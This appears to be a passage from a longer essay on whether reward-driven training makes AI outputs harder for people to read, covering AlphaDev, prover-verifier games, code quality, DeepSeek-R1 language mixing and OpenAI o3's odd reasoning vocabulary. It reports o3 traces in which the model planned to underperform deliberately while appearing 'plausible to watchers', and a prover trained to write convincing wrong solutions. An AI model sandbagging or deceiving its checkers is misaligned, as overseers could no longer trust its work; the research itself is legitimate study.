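### AlphaDev's sorting programs

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a DeepMind program that was rewarded only for making its code correct and fast. It wrote routines for sorting lists of a few items. Programs that sort long lists break them into short ones and call these routines many times, so a small speedup adds up.

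The researchers turned the task into a single-player game. On each turn AlphaDev adds one assembly instruction, a basic command such as "copy this value" or "compare these two". The game then runs the unfinished program on test lists and compares the results with the sorted lists. The reward combines correctness with speed, which the researchers measured either by counting instructions or by timing the program. AlphaDev used an extended version of AlphaZero's learning method and started without any human programs to imitate, so its code shows what this kind of reward produces from scratch rather than how it changes an existing style.

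The table gives the number of instructions in the routines it found when the reward counted length.

| Routine sorts | AlphaDev | Best human version |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 items | 17 | 18 |
| Exactly 4 items | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly 5 items | 42 | 46 |
| Up to 3 items | 21 | 33 |
| Up to 4 items | 37 | 66 |
| Up to 5 items | 63 | 115 |

For the routines that handle inputs of several lengths, fewer instructions didn't always mean a faster program. When the researchers rewarded measured running time instead, AlphaDev's versions took 4 to 6 per cent less time than the human-written ones.

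One of AlphaDev's shortcuts, which Mankowitz and colleagues call the swap move, is simple enough to check by hand. The standard way to sort three values A, B and C first orders B and C so that B is no larger than C. The human version then computes the smallest value as `min(A, B, C)`. AlphaDev's version computes `min(A, B)`, which gives the same result because C can't be smaller than B, and uses one fewer instruction. With A = 5, B = 2 and C = 7, both versions output 2, 5 and 7.

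A maintainer who saw only the shortened part would probably think it was a mistake. Given 5, 7 and 2 without the earlier comparison, it would output 5, 7 and 5 and lose the 2. A one-line comment would explain that the code relies on that comparison, but the game had no move for writing comments.

AlphaDev's routine for sorting up to four items differs more from the human one, which checks the length of the list and then calls a separate routine for that length. AlphaDev's version first sorts the first three items of any list longer than two. If there is a fourth item, it then uses a simplified routine that relies on the first three already being in order. Mankowitz and colleagues could show the whole design in a small flow diagram.

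The researchers then reverse-engineered the routines for three, four and five items into C++, which is easier for programmers to read, and submitted them to a widely used standard library. The library's maintainers accepted them after a review, the first change to these routines in more than ten years. Lists of five items sorted up to 70 per cent faster, and lists of more than 250,000 items about 1.7 per cent faster. For five items, the researchers chose a program with 43 instructions over the shortest one because it led to more efficient C++. The maintainers therefore look after a human translation of AlphaDev's work, which was practical to make because the original programs were only a few dozen instructions long.

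### A circuit that resisted explanation and programs that didn't

Even a short design can be hard for people to understand. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to configure a chip to distinguish tones of 1 and 10 kilohertz. A computer scored each configuration by how well it separated the tones, then made altered copies of the best ones. The final circuit used only part of an area of 100 cells and had no clock to keep the cells in step. Some cells had no visible connection to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a fixed value. Later analysis explained much, but not all, of the circuit's behaviour.

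AlphaDev's instructions have published meanings, and engineers design processors so that those meanings don't vary from chip to chip. Thompson's evolutionary method was free to exploit the electrical properties of one piece of silicon, and the resulting circuit worked less well when he moved it to another area of the same chip. The circuit was specialized to that silicon, much as a Hanabi program can be specialized to the habits of one partner.

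FunSearch, which DeepMind announced in 2023, shows that searching by score can produce readable results. A language model proposes short Python functions, a separate program scores what they produce, and the best ones go back to the model as examples to improve on. The researchers used it to look for the largest collection of points in which no three lie on a line, and in eight dimensions it found a larger collection than any known before. They could read the winning programs, and in one they noticed an unexpected symmetry, which they used to narrow the search and improve a related result.

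FunSearch used scores to select programs but not to retrain the language model, which had learned to write code from human examples. This resembles reranking captions, but it protects less against unreadable output because each round builds on programs selected in the previous one, so odd features could accumulate. Even so, every addition comes from a model that writes code roughly as people do.

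### Solutions that people struggle to check

A program can also grade solutions to mathematical problems by comparing the final answer with the correct one, but a person may want to know whether the working supports that answer. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested what happens to the working when training rewards only a correct answer.

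The experiments used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and primary-school word problems. The model that wrote the solutions had already been lightly trained on mathematical text, including human derivations, and its solutions were easy to follow. Reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty then made it much more accurate. The solutions also grew longer, because the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training they became largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still right. After about 8,000 training steps the solutions reached the maximum length, and accuracy dropped sharply.

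Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 contractors and gave them 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. The solutions came from the original model and from the model after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, balanced between right and wrong. The contractors judged the original model's solutions reliably but became slower and less accurate on the trained model's. OpenAI's *prover verifier games improve legibility*, a summary for general readers, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the trained model's solutions. The decline was largest on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where a human check would be most useful.

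Someone with a 45-second limit will do worse on a solution that works through the problem three times, even if every line is clear, so the errors reflect length as well as obscure wording. Compression also doesn't easily explain why the solutions grew longer. Solving a problem in several ways may have helped the model, since an answer is more likely to be right when two methods agree on it, but that wouldn't explain why the later text became unintelligible.

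### Training against a weaker checker

The remedy that Kirchner and colleagues propose adds a second model, the verifier, which is much smaller and learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The model that writes the solutions is called the prover, and its instructions give it one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier. In the sneaky role it should write a wrong solution that the verifier will accept. Training takes place in rounds:

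1. Train the verifier on a mixture of right and wrong solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. Train the prover against this verifier by reinforcement learning, with the two roles equally common.
3. Return both models to their starting points and add the new solutions to the verifier's training material for the next round.

The sneaky role is meant to stop the verifier from judging solutions by their appearance. If wrong solutions always looked careless, the verifier could score well just by spotting carelessness, and it would then accept a neat solution with a false step.

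The reward depends on `V'`, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for other solutions to the same problem:

| Verifier's score | Solution fits the role | Solution doesn't fit the role |
|---|---|---|
| Above average | `V'` | `−V'` |
| Average or below | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the prover gets a reward of 0.8 for a correct solution that scores 0.8 above average, and −0.8 for an incorrect one with the same score. A correct solution that scores below average gets −1, which is lower still. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately prioritized convincing the verifier over getting the answer right. When they tried a reward that put correctness first, the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

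With the better reward, the contractors judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, they could check these solutions as well as they could check the original model's. The prover also solved substantially more problems than at the start, but still fewer than the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this last difference a legibility tax.

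The method worked with verifiers trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the prover. With a verifier ten times smaller than the low end of that range, the prover learned to write nonsense. Asked how old a girl's father was, it produced sentences about "useful notations" and then an answer of 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard for people to read. The prover may not learn to write clearly if the verifier can follow almost anything. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that other settings would have worked for these two sizes.

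The same training also makes the prover better at deceiving people when it plays the sneaky role. In an early round, its wrong answer to a problem about a lemonade stall digressed into whether the seller had a plan. In a later problem, two flatmates split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet. Each gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet, so they need 2.875 gallons and must buy three, at $75 each. The sneaky solution set out every step neatly but gave the result of the division as 3.25, rounded it up to four gallons and put each flatmate's share at $100. In a pilot study, ten people became worse at spotting such errors from round to round, but this is weak evidence because they saw the rounds in order over a month and may have been getting tired.

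The tax might be lower if the prover's text didn't have to serve both as its own working and as an explanation for the reader. Kirchner and colleagues suggest giving these jobs to separate models, and Kim and Lee (2026) try this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train a solver only for correctness, then train a "translator" to turn its fixed solutions into a form that a weaker system can check. The solver can then keep whatever style helps it, much as AlphaDev did before people rewrote its routines in C++. The translation helps someone check the answer, but it may not show how the solver reached it.

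It's also unclear how far the results extend beyond simple arithmetic. The study used one set of fairly easy problems with standard solutions, and the method can only be trained on problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hoped to apply it to code but hadn't done so.

### Does a reward for passing tests make code harder to read?

The most direct test would be to train a model only on whether its code passes tests, then compare the readability of its code before and after. No such study appears to have been published, though the literature is large enough that one may exist. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and discusses two features of training that might make the code wordy. The first is that models trained on human preferences can earn more reward simply by writing more. The second is a bias in group relative policy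 optimisation (GRPO), a common policy gradient method that compares several attempts at the same task. Kadam notes that nobody has directly studied how either one affects code quality.

GRPO is biased because it divides each attempt's update by the attempt's length. If a wrong answer scores −1, each token is penalised by 0.01 when the answer is 100 tokens long, but by only 0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Because long failures are penalised less per token, the model may drift towards longer output even though length earns no reward.

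The closest controlled comparison is in Robeyns and Aitchison's *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025). They trained three small models on 200 Python problems, with and without a reward for code quality. They scored quality with programs that check for faults such as unused code, excessive complexity and missing documentation. Each fault has a weight from 0.5 (trivial) to 10 (critical), and the score is `1 / (1 + total weight)`. A single medium fault, with a weight of 2.5, lowers the score from 1 to about 0.29. In the runs that rewarded quality, this score made up 50 per cent of the total reward, passing tests 30 per cent and correct formatting 20 per cent.

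| Model | Quality, without and with the quality reward | Share of tests passed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766, 0.878 | 0.567, 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859, 0.894 | 0.601, 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791, 0.864 | 0.305, 0.217 |

The automatic score was bound to improve because the models had trained on it, so human judgement is better evidence. Experts compared 159 pairs of programs without knowing which Qwen model had written which, and preferred the program from the model trained for quality in 78.6 per cent of them. That model's code was also shorter on average. The smallest model passed 8.8 percentage points fewer tests with the extra reward, so Robeyns and Aitchison's conclusion that the reward didn't harm correctness doesn't hold for it.

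The experiment shows that a model rewarded for passing tests could still write better code. It doesn't show that this reward made the code worse than it was before training, because it only compares two rewards. The quality score would also miss some kinds of drift, since a program that checks naming conventions would accept `tax` as the name of a discount.

Code can be optimized to score well on an automatic measure of readability without becoming easier to read. Kadam's review includes cases in which models trained on a single quality signal learned to write trivial code, and others in which repairs satisfied the checking program but not human reviewers. Kadam also compared two methods that used the same number of model calls. Asking the model to fix the problems a checking program flagged left fewer flagged problems than generating several programs and keeping the one that ranked best.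 But a language model acting as judge rated the repaired code lower for every model tested.

Surveys of AI-written code give more recent and much larger samples, but they can't isolate the effect of a reward. Several of them find problems:

- Kadam cites a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extended their own programs. The agents' code was 2.3 times as wordy as code in 473 open-source projects, and it usually deteriorated as they added to it. Instructions to write good code improved the starting point but didn't slow the decline.
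- *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (2026) examined 403 changes that agents had made to improve readability. The changes often came with lower scores for maintainability and higher complexity.
- Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared 33,596 sets of changes by agents with 6,618 by people. Projects later removed 7.3 per cent of the functions and classes that agents had added, and 4.1 per cent of those that people had added. The median time to removal was 3 days for agents and 34 for people.

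The surveys don't all agree. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which programmers modified agents' code less often than human code, which could mean that it needed less attention or that people were reluctant to touch it. It also cites a finding that 22.7 per cent of the agent-introduced faults counted by automatic checks were still in the latest version of the code. Kadam also cites work in which language models wrote shorter but more complicated programs than people did, so models' code isn't always wordy.

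These agents differ from human programmers in far more than their reward. They work from different instructions, often on different kinds of task, and their developers train them by several methods. AI-written code also had faults before rewards for passing tests became common. In an early test of GitHub Copilot that Kadam describes, about 40 per cent of 1,689 programs had security weaknesses, though the model behind Copilot had learned by imitating public code. Across thirteen current models, Kadam found that maintainability rose with general ability, whereas the newest models should perhaps write the least maintainable code if reward training steadily eroded quality. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward either, because stronger models also differ in size and training data.

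### "Claudish"

Users of coding agents have also complained about the agents' English. The nickname "Claudish", for the style of the Claude models, became popular in 2026. slhck.info's *Have you ever noticed Claudish speech?* (2026) tentatively credits the word to Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng also applies the word to other coding agents and describes a compressed style built on technical phrases such as "gated on" and "load-bearing". Most of these phrases already existed in specialist fields. Deng finds Claude distinctive for how often it uses them and how it packs them into short statements of complicated relationships.

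The complaint on slhck.info is partly about too much argument. Its author objects to text that refutes claims nobody has made, and to phrases such as "it does not survive contact with the source data". He thinks this sounds like a system proving its reasoning when it should be informing a reader. This is a different fault from too much compression and may have a different cause.

Sullivan and Koller present Claudish as a case of language drift, and the slhck.info post assumes that reinforcement learning is responsible. Neither gives evidence that Claude's style came from a particular stage of its training. A reward for completing tasks could have produced it, but so could imitation of technical documents, raters' preference for brief replies, or developers' instructions to the agents. The agents' public replies also differ in kind from the far stranger private reasoning of some OpenAI models,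 so a cause of one may not apply to the other.

Readers have begun to adapt. Some users tell their agents to write in Simplified Technical English, a restricted form of English designed for technical manuals. Deng built a translator with a dictionary of common expressions, and it received more than a million views on X. He has also caught himself calling things "byte-identical". If enough programmers pick up such phrases, they will find Claudish easier to read even if the models don't change. User complaints are therefore a poor measure of whether the style is still drifting. Anthropic could look for the cause by comparing how versions of a model saved before and after each stage of training reply to the same requests.

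## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the mixing of languages

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1. R1-Zero learned to reason without human examples, and its reasoning traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek changed the training to make the traces readable, and it published an account of the changes.

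### Training on answers alone

DeepSeek's researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. They gave the model an accuracy reward when its final answer matched the known one or its code passed tests, and a format reward when it put its reasoning between two markers. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that the researchers put no other constraint on the reasoning so that they could watch how it developed.

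The training method was GRPO, which weights each of several attempts at a question by

`(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards`

If two of four attempts are right and score 1, and the other two are wrong and score 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The right attempts therefore get a weight of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training makes every word of the right attempts more likely, whatever language it is in.

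GRPO also includes a KL penalty for diverging from the starting model, but the researchers periodically replaced that model with the latest version of the one they were training. This kind of penalty slows the model's drift from its starting point without limiting how far it can eventually go.

The January paper reports that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives a final score of 77.9 per cent. Its reasoning traces grew to thousands of tokens as the model began to check its work and try other approaches.

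### How much R1-Zero mixed languages

*DeepSeek-R1* reports "poor readability" and says responses might mix languages or lack the formatting that makes an answer easy to find. Guo and colleagues say the model occasionally combined English and Chinese in one trace, and they link this to the base model's training on those two languages. These problems are milder than those reported for the negotiation bots, whose messages were no longer grammatical.

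Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, measured the mixing in ten models, seven of which are shown in the table. They used English and Chinese versions of MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, and counted a switch wherever the text changed language, ignoring formulas. "Preference training" rewards replies that people like.

| Model | Training | Chinese problems with a switch | Average switches per problem |
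|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Text prediction only | 14.8% | 1.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation and preference training | 8.8% | 0.36 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR, later version | 29.2% | 6.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Imitation and preference training | 8.4% | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR from the base model | 10.9% | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR with a reward for using one language | 27.1% | 4.39 |

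On the English problems, none of these models switched languages more than 0.6 per cent of the time. The Qwen results fit the idea that RLVR causes mixing, but the DeepSeek results fit it poorly. R1-Zero mixed languages only slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, and less than R1, even though R1's training discouraged mixing.

Li and colleagues suggest that their sampling method may explain this. They always chose the most probable next token, a method DeepSeek's researchers avoided because it made long outputs more repetitive and the results less stable. The count may therefore misrepresent R1-Zero's usual output, but it still makes the extent of the mixing uncertain.

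### Readable examples before reinforcement learning

For R1, the researchers first taught the base model a readable style, in a stage they call the cold start. They collected several R1-Zero traces for each of thousands of questions and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a natural, conversational style, and a language model rewrote more using these as examples. The researchers also had DeepSeek-V3 translate the reasoning into the language of the question. After people checked the results, the researchers trained the base model to imitate them.

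Reinforcement learning then began from a model that usually wrote readable traces, so early successes tended to reinforce readable text. However, the model still often mixed languages during this training, especially when the questions were in several languages.

The examples also changed R1's tone. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". *DeepSeek-R1* says the motive was mainly to please users, and warns that the style may lead them to trust the model too much, because it reflects the developers' design more than any humanlike intelligence. The researchers also acknowledge that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential that human habits would limit.

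### The language-consistency reward

To reduce the mixing, the researchers added a second score to the accuracy reward:

`language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace`

Suppose the question is in Chinese and 50 of the trace's 1,000 words are English. The language reward is 0.95, and a correct answer adds 1. A correct answer with reasoning entirely in the wrong language still gets a total reward of 1, the same as a wrong answer with reasoning entirely in Chinese.

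On questions that the model already answers reliably, GRPO can make a few foreign words matter as much as a mistake does on other questions, even though accuracy seems to count for more. Suppose all four attempts at a question are correct, but two are entirely in Chinese and two are 98 per cent Chinese. The totals are 2.00 and 1.98, with an average of 1.99 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The weights are therefore +1 and −1, the same as for right and wrong answers in the earlier example.

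The reward measures only which language the words belong to. When the target language is Chinese, a reasoning trace written entirely in Chinese would earn the full reward even if it were nonsense or used words with meanings private to the model.

After this stage, the researchers generated about 600,000 correct reasoning samples, discarding traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. They retrained the base model on these and about 200,000 other samples, then finished with more reinforcement learning. R1's readability therefore comes from examples and filtering as well as the language reward.

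### What readability cost

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the language reward slightly lowered performance. The test used a single model with 7 billion parameters, which had already learned to reason by imitating R1's outputs. With the reward, its maths scores were comparable and its coding scores slightly worse. The researchers show the loss in a graph but don't state its size. R1 is nearly 100 times larger, and the loss could be different at that scale.

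The scores that Guo and colleagues give for successive stages of the full-sized model, in per cent, provide some context:

| Test | R1-Zero | After the readable examples | After reinforcement learning with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese maths olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
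| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

Training on the readable examples lowered the maths and science scores considerably, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. Later training recovered much of the loss. The final R1 scores 9.3 points lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad but 15.9 points higher in coding, so a more readable model can also be better at some tasks. Each stage changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the table how much the language reward lowered scores.

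### Forcing a model to use one language

A researcher can also prevent mixing after training by blocking every token of the unwanted language. Li and colleagues did this with QwQ-32B-Preview, the model that mixed languages most. Forcing it to write only in Chinese lowered its accuracy on the Chinese version of MATH500 by 5.6 percentage points, but raised its accuracy on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. They think the model was better at the examination questions in Chinese but switched to English anyway.

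They acknowledge that blocking words may itself do harm. If the most probable next word is English, blocking it forces the model to continue with a less likely one, and a model trained to reason in Chinese might be harmed less. They also trained a small network to predict which language switches would help, then used it to block some switches and force others. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the entrance examination. These gains varied a good deal with the test problems, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 points.

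Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, restricted the script in which models could reason, instead of the language. They tested three models of 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, all trained on R1's outputs, on logic puzzles. For questions in English, French and Chinese, reasoning in the question's own script was about as accurate as reasoning freely. For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, the question's own script gave the worst results. Reasoning in the Latin alphabet raised accuracy on Hindi questions by 44 to 115 per cent.

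Allowing both the Latin alphabet and Chinese characters was no better than allowing only one. This suggests that the models gained from using a language they knew well, and that switching between languages did not help. But the restriction is coarse, because a model limited to the Latin alphabet can still mix French and English. Wang and colleagues also cite a study by Xie and colleagues in which answers to logic puzzles were more accurate when they did not mix languages.

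*Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) tested models trained by reinforcement learning on Chinese or German. Without a language reward, their reasoning stayed in the training language 0.0 per cent of the time. A model that reasoned entirely in English would also score zero, so this figure doesn't necessarily indicate mixing. Adding a reward for language consistency raised the figure to as much as 99.9 per cent for German, but accuracy fell.

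These experiments give only limited support to a general trade-off between readability and performance. Keeping to one language lowered one model's score by several points on one test and raised it on another, and it barely lowered the scores of three models in English, French or Chinese. The large losses came in languages the models knew less well, where reasoning in English instead would still be readable to many people. Sullivan and Koller consider R1's loss consistent with their theorem that limiting drift limits reward, but a slight loss in coding by one 7-billion-parameter model is weak evidence for such a general claim.

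### Why models mix languages

Language mixing may persist because it helps the model solve problems. Li and colleagues examined saved versions of a small reasoning model and found that mixing increased during training. Among attempts at the same problem, those that mixed languages were right more often, so GRPO would have reinforced the mixing. Li and colleagues also give examples where switching languages seems useful. The English word "undefined" is a single token, while each of two Chinese equivalents takes two tokens and is more ambiguous.

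But the mixed attempts may have succeeded because they were longer and therefore more thorough. Li and colleagues found that longer traces mix languages more. In that case, the mixing would be incidental, and training would have reinforced it because it appeared in successful attempts, like the paragraphs about income in the loan experiment. The model also sometimes switched languages completely when it was stuck, and often still failed.

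The training data explains the direction of the change better than random drift does. QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages on 77.4 per cent of Chinese problems and only 0.6 per cent of English ones. We wouldn't expect random drift to move the wording so consistently towards English. Wang and colleagues likewise found that mixing was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese.

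Wang and colleagues show that mixing doesn't require reinforcement learning. They compared models before and after training on R1's outputs and measured mixing by entropy, which is zero when a trace uses one language and grows as the text is spread more evenly over several. For the 70-billion-parameter model, average entropy rose from 0.07 to 0.23, even though the model had learned to reason only by imitation and DeepSeek had removed mixed-language traces from the examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that the examples were mostly in Chinese and English, which would have taught the model to use those languages even for questions in French or Arabic.

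Languages probably also mix partly because little in training discourages it. Wang and colleagues found that the final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question while the reasoning mixed languages, as one would expect if only the answers were trained to suit the reader. Li and colleagues found little mixing after imitation and preference training, but the RLVR models had also been through other stages of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

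### Bilingual people also switch languages

Bilingual people alternate between languages, which linguists call code-switching. Because this is ordinary human behaviour, Sullivan and Koller doubt that language mixing counts as drift under their own definition of drift as distance from human language. Li and colleagues note that people switch to be more precise or to fill a gap in their vocabulary, and find similar patterns in the model's traces, such as English technical terms in Chinese sentences.

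The objection is sound for many of these traces. Someone who reads both languages can follow a Chinese sentence that contains "polynomial long division", and other readers can have it translated, because the words keep their usual meanings. A translator would have to learn the convention before translating a Hanabi hint or "punk" used to mean a child.

Human code-switching doesn't account for every case of language mixing in models. It is much more common in speech than in the written text that models learn from, and people normally do it with someone who knows both languages, while a model may switch regardless of who is reading. In Wang and colleagues' puzzles, the 70-billion-parameter model answered Arabic questions with reasoning in Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese, which very few people could read unaided.

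### Later reasoning models

Mixing decreased in some later models but didn't disappear. QwQ-32B mixed languages on far fewer problems than its preview version, and Li and colleagues suspect that its developers had added a constraint. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B, from the same developers, had an average entropy of 0.04 on elementary maths but 0.35 on college maths. Guo and colleagues say that R1 may still reason and reply in English when a question is in neither English nor Chinese.

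*Think Natively* (2025) proposes a stricter reward, which is 0 if the reasoning and the answer are both entirely in the language of the question and −1 otherwise. If a detector finds that 5 per cent of a trace is in another language, the model loses a full point, whereas R1's reward would deduct only 0.05. Another reward uses the model's English reasoning to guide improvements in its reasoning in other languages. If this works, keeping to the reader's language should reduce accuracy less, because the model would no longer reason so much better in English.

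## The strange vocabulary of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, writes its traces mostly in English, but they are harder to follow than traces that mix Chinese and English. A few familiar words, such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "marinade", keep appearing in places where they make little sense.

Most of the public examples come from a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In one trace, o3 wrote "we can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Another contains "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". In a third, o3 was working out whether to admit that it had deliberately failed a test. It repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, wrote "Ok I'm going insane", and then returned to the question in fairly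 clear English.

Some of the odd usage is easy to follow. While planning to give poor predictions on purpose, o3 wrote that "we also want to appear plausible to watchers", where "watchers" evidently means people who might check its work.

The traces of GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, have some of the same features. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, printed parts of them in its evaluation. They include the fragments "Ear illusions", "Now overshadow" and "Now sedation", and sentences that break off at a stray pair of quotation marks where a word should be. They also include long runs of dots. A reader counted the dots and found exactly 16 in nearly every run, although METR had cut some to save space.

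OpenAI normally shows users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the trace itself. Almost everything known about this vocabulary therefore comes from OpenAI and a few outside groups with special access, and other researchers can't repeat their counts.

### How often the words occur and what they mean

Bronson Schoen, who led the Apollo study, has probably read more of these traces than almost anyone, and he describes them at length in Cognitive Revolution's 2026 podcast interview *RL's a Hell of a Drug*. He and his colleagues counted the odd words in traces from versions of o3 saved during its capabilities training, the stage of reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve problems. The words were at first about as rare as in web pages from 2017, before language models wrote much of the web, but they then became far more common.

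In the published counts, "overshadow" appears up to 60,000 times as often as in web text. The ratio is large partly because the word is normally rare. If it occurred once in ten million words of web text, 60,000 times that rate would be six uses per thousand words.

How often each word appears also depends on the task. Some tasks produce "illusions" constantly, and others produce much more "marinade". One reader searched the published traces from a test of deliberate failure and found "marinade" 114 times, 100 of them in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". Traces on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, contain even more of the odd words for their length than traces on tests of honesty and obedience. The vocabulary therefore can't be mainly a way of talking about deception.

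Schoen at first hoped to compile a dictionary, but the words don't have stable meanings. "Craft" is one of the clearer ones, since o3 usually writes "Let's craft" when it has finished reasoning and is about to write its reply. "Illusions" is sometimes close to ordinary English, as in having illusions of passing a test, but it doesn't consistently refer to hiding something. Schoen's rough impression is that such words make sense about a third of the time.

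Some meanings also changed during training. Early on, "watchers" and "scoreboard" tended to refer to something inside the task, such as a program that checks the answer. Later they referred more often to somebody outside it who would judge the model. The researchers used a language model to classify these uses, so the result depends on how that model interpreted the traces. If the classification is right, this is semantic drift like the use of "punk" for a child in the translation game, except that these words have several new meanings instead of one.

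### Jose's comparison of 14 models

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) tested whether other reasoning models also write like this. It compared 14 models, none from OpenAI, on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six versions of Claude. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained to imitate R1's outputs. Jose removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder and had GPT-4o grade the legibility of the reasoning, with 1 for clear text and higher scores for text that is harder to read.

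One question was how many products a chemical reaction could have. R1's trace began in plain English and scored 1. A later part scored 5 and contained the phrase "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2". A reader who knows chemistry can still follow this, because "Sibelius" has replaced only the end of "benzyne". By the end, R1 was writing "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one", which scored 8.

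Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible traces. The average score was 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1 and 3.78 for QwQ. Larger models weren't consistently better or worse. Legibility usually declined as a trace went on, but the models always returned to readable text for the final answer, so they could still write it. Harder questions led to less legible traces, even after Jose adjusted for the traces' greater length.

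DeepSeek-V3 almost never wrote illegible text. R1 and R1-Zero were trained from the same base model, so Jose thinks reinforcement learning probably caused the illegibility. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because V3 also had imitation and preference training that R1-Zero did not.

### Did the models need the illegible text?

Jose then tested whether the strange text helped QwQ. He cut each trace at the first section that scored 6 or more and made the model answer immediately, using only what came before. Wrong answers increased by 36 per cent. He concluded that the model was making some use of the illegible parts.

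A commenter objected that the cut removed too much. Suppose a model adds 43, 29, 86 and 12, and writes "marinade" several times between the steps. If the nonsense begins after the first step, cutting the trace there leaves only 43 + 29 = 72. The model loses the later sums too, so it will probably get the answer wrong even if "marinade" did nothing. Jose repeated the test with sections of 500 characters instead of 5,000 and got similar results. Smaller sections locate the start of the nonsense more accurately, but the test still removes everything after it.

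The commenter suggested deleting only the nonsensical words and then training the model on the edited traces so that it adapted to their absence. He was 90 per cent confident that accuracy would fall by no more than 3 per cent. Jose expected a larger loss for traces as illegible as o3's, partly because it is hard to tell which words are nonsense. When he asked a Claude model to explain one of the illegible passages, it only reported being confused. Neither had run the experiment.

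In a second test, Jose checked whether illegible reasoning works better than legible reasoning. Jose sampled 100 answers from QwQ to each question and compared the legibility of the traces with whether the answers were right. Less legible traces did better on some questions and worse on others, and the average correlation was 0.061, which is close to zero. If QwQ had found a more powerful way of thinking than English, we would expect its less legible traces to succeed more often.

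The two results are compatible, because a model may need the text it has written, strange or not, to reach an answer, and still do equally well when it happens to write plain English. A comment on Jose's post, by the same writer as *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026), describes a related test. QwQ answered more accurately when given a complete trace with a worse legibility score, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for trace length.

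### A fault in how the model was served

Because DeepSeek published R1's parameters, many companies run copies of it and sell access. Jose used R1 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to these companies, and his went to one called Targon. The blogger nostalgebraist, who had used R1 a lot, thought the examples looked wrong. They reminded him of the nearly random mixtures of words R1 produces when a company has set it up badly.

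nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, ran Jose's code again with the same questions but a different company, Novita. As far as he could tell, both companies stored the model's parameters at the same reduced precision.

| R1's results on GPQA questions | Targon, Jose's data | Novita, re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
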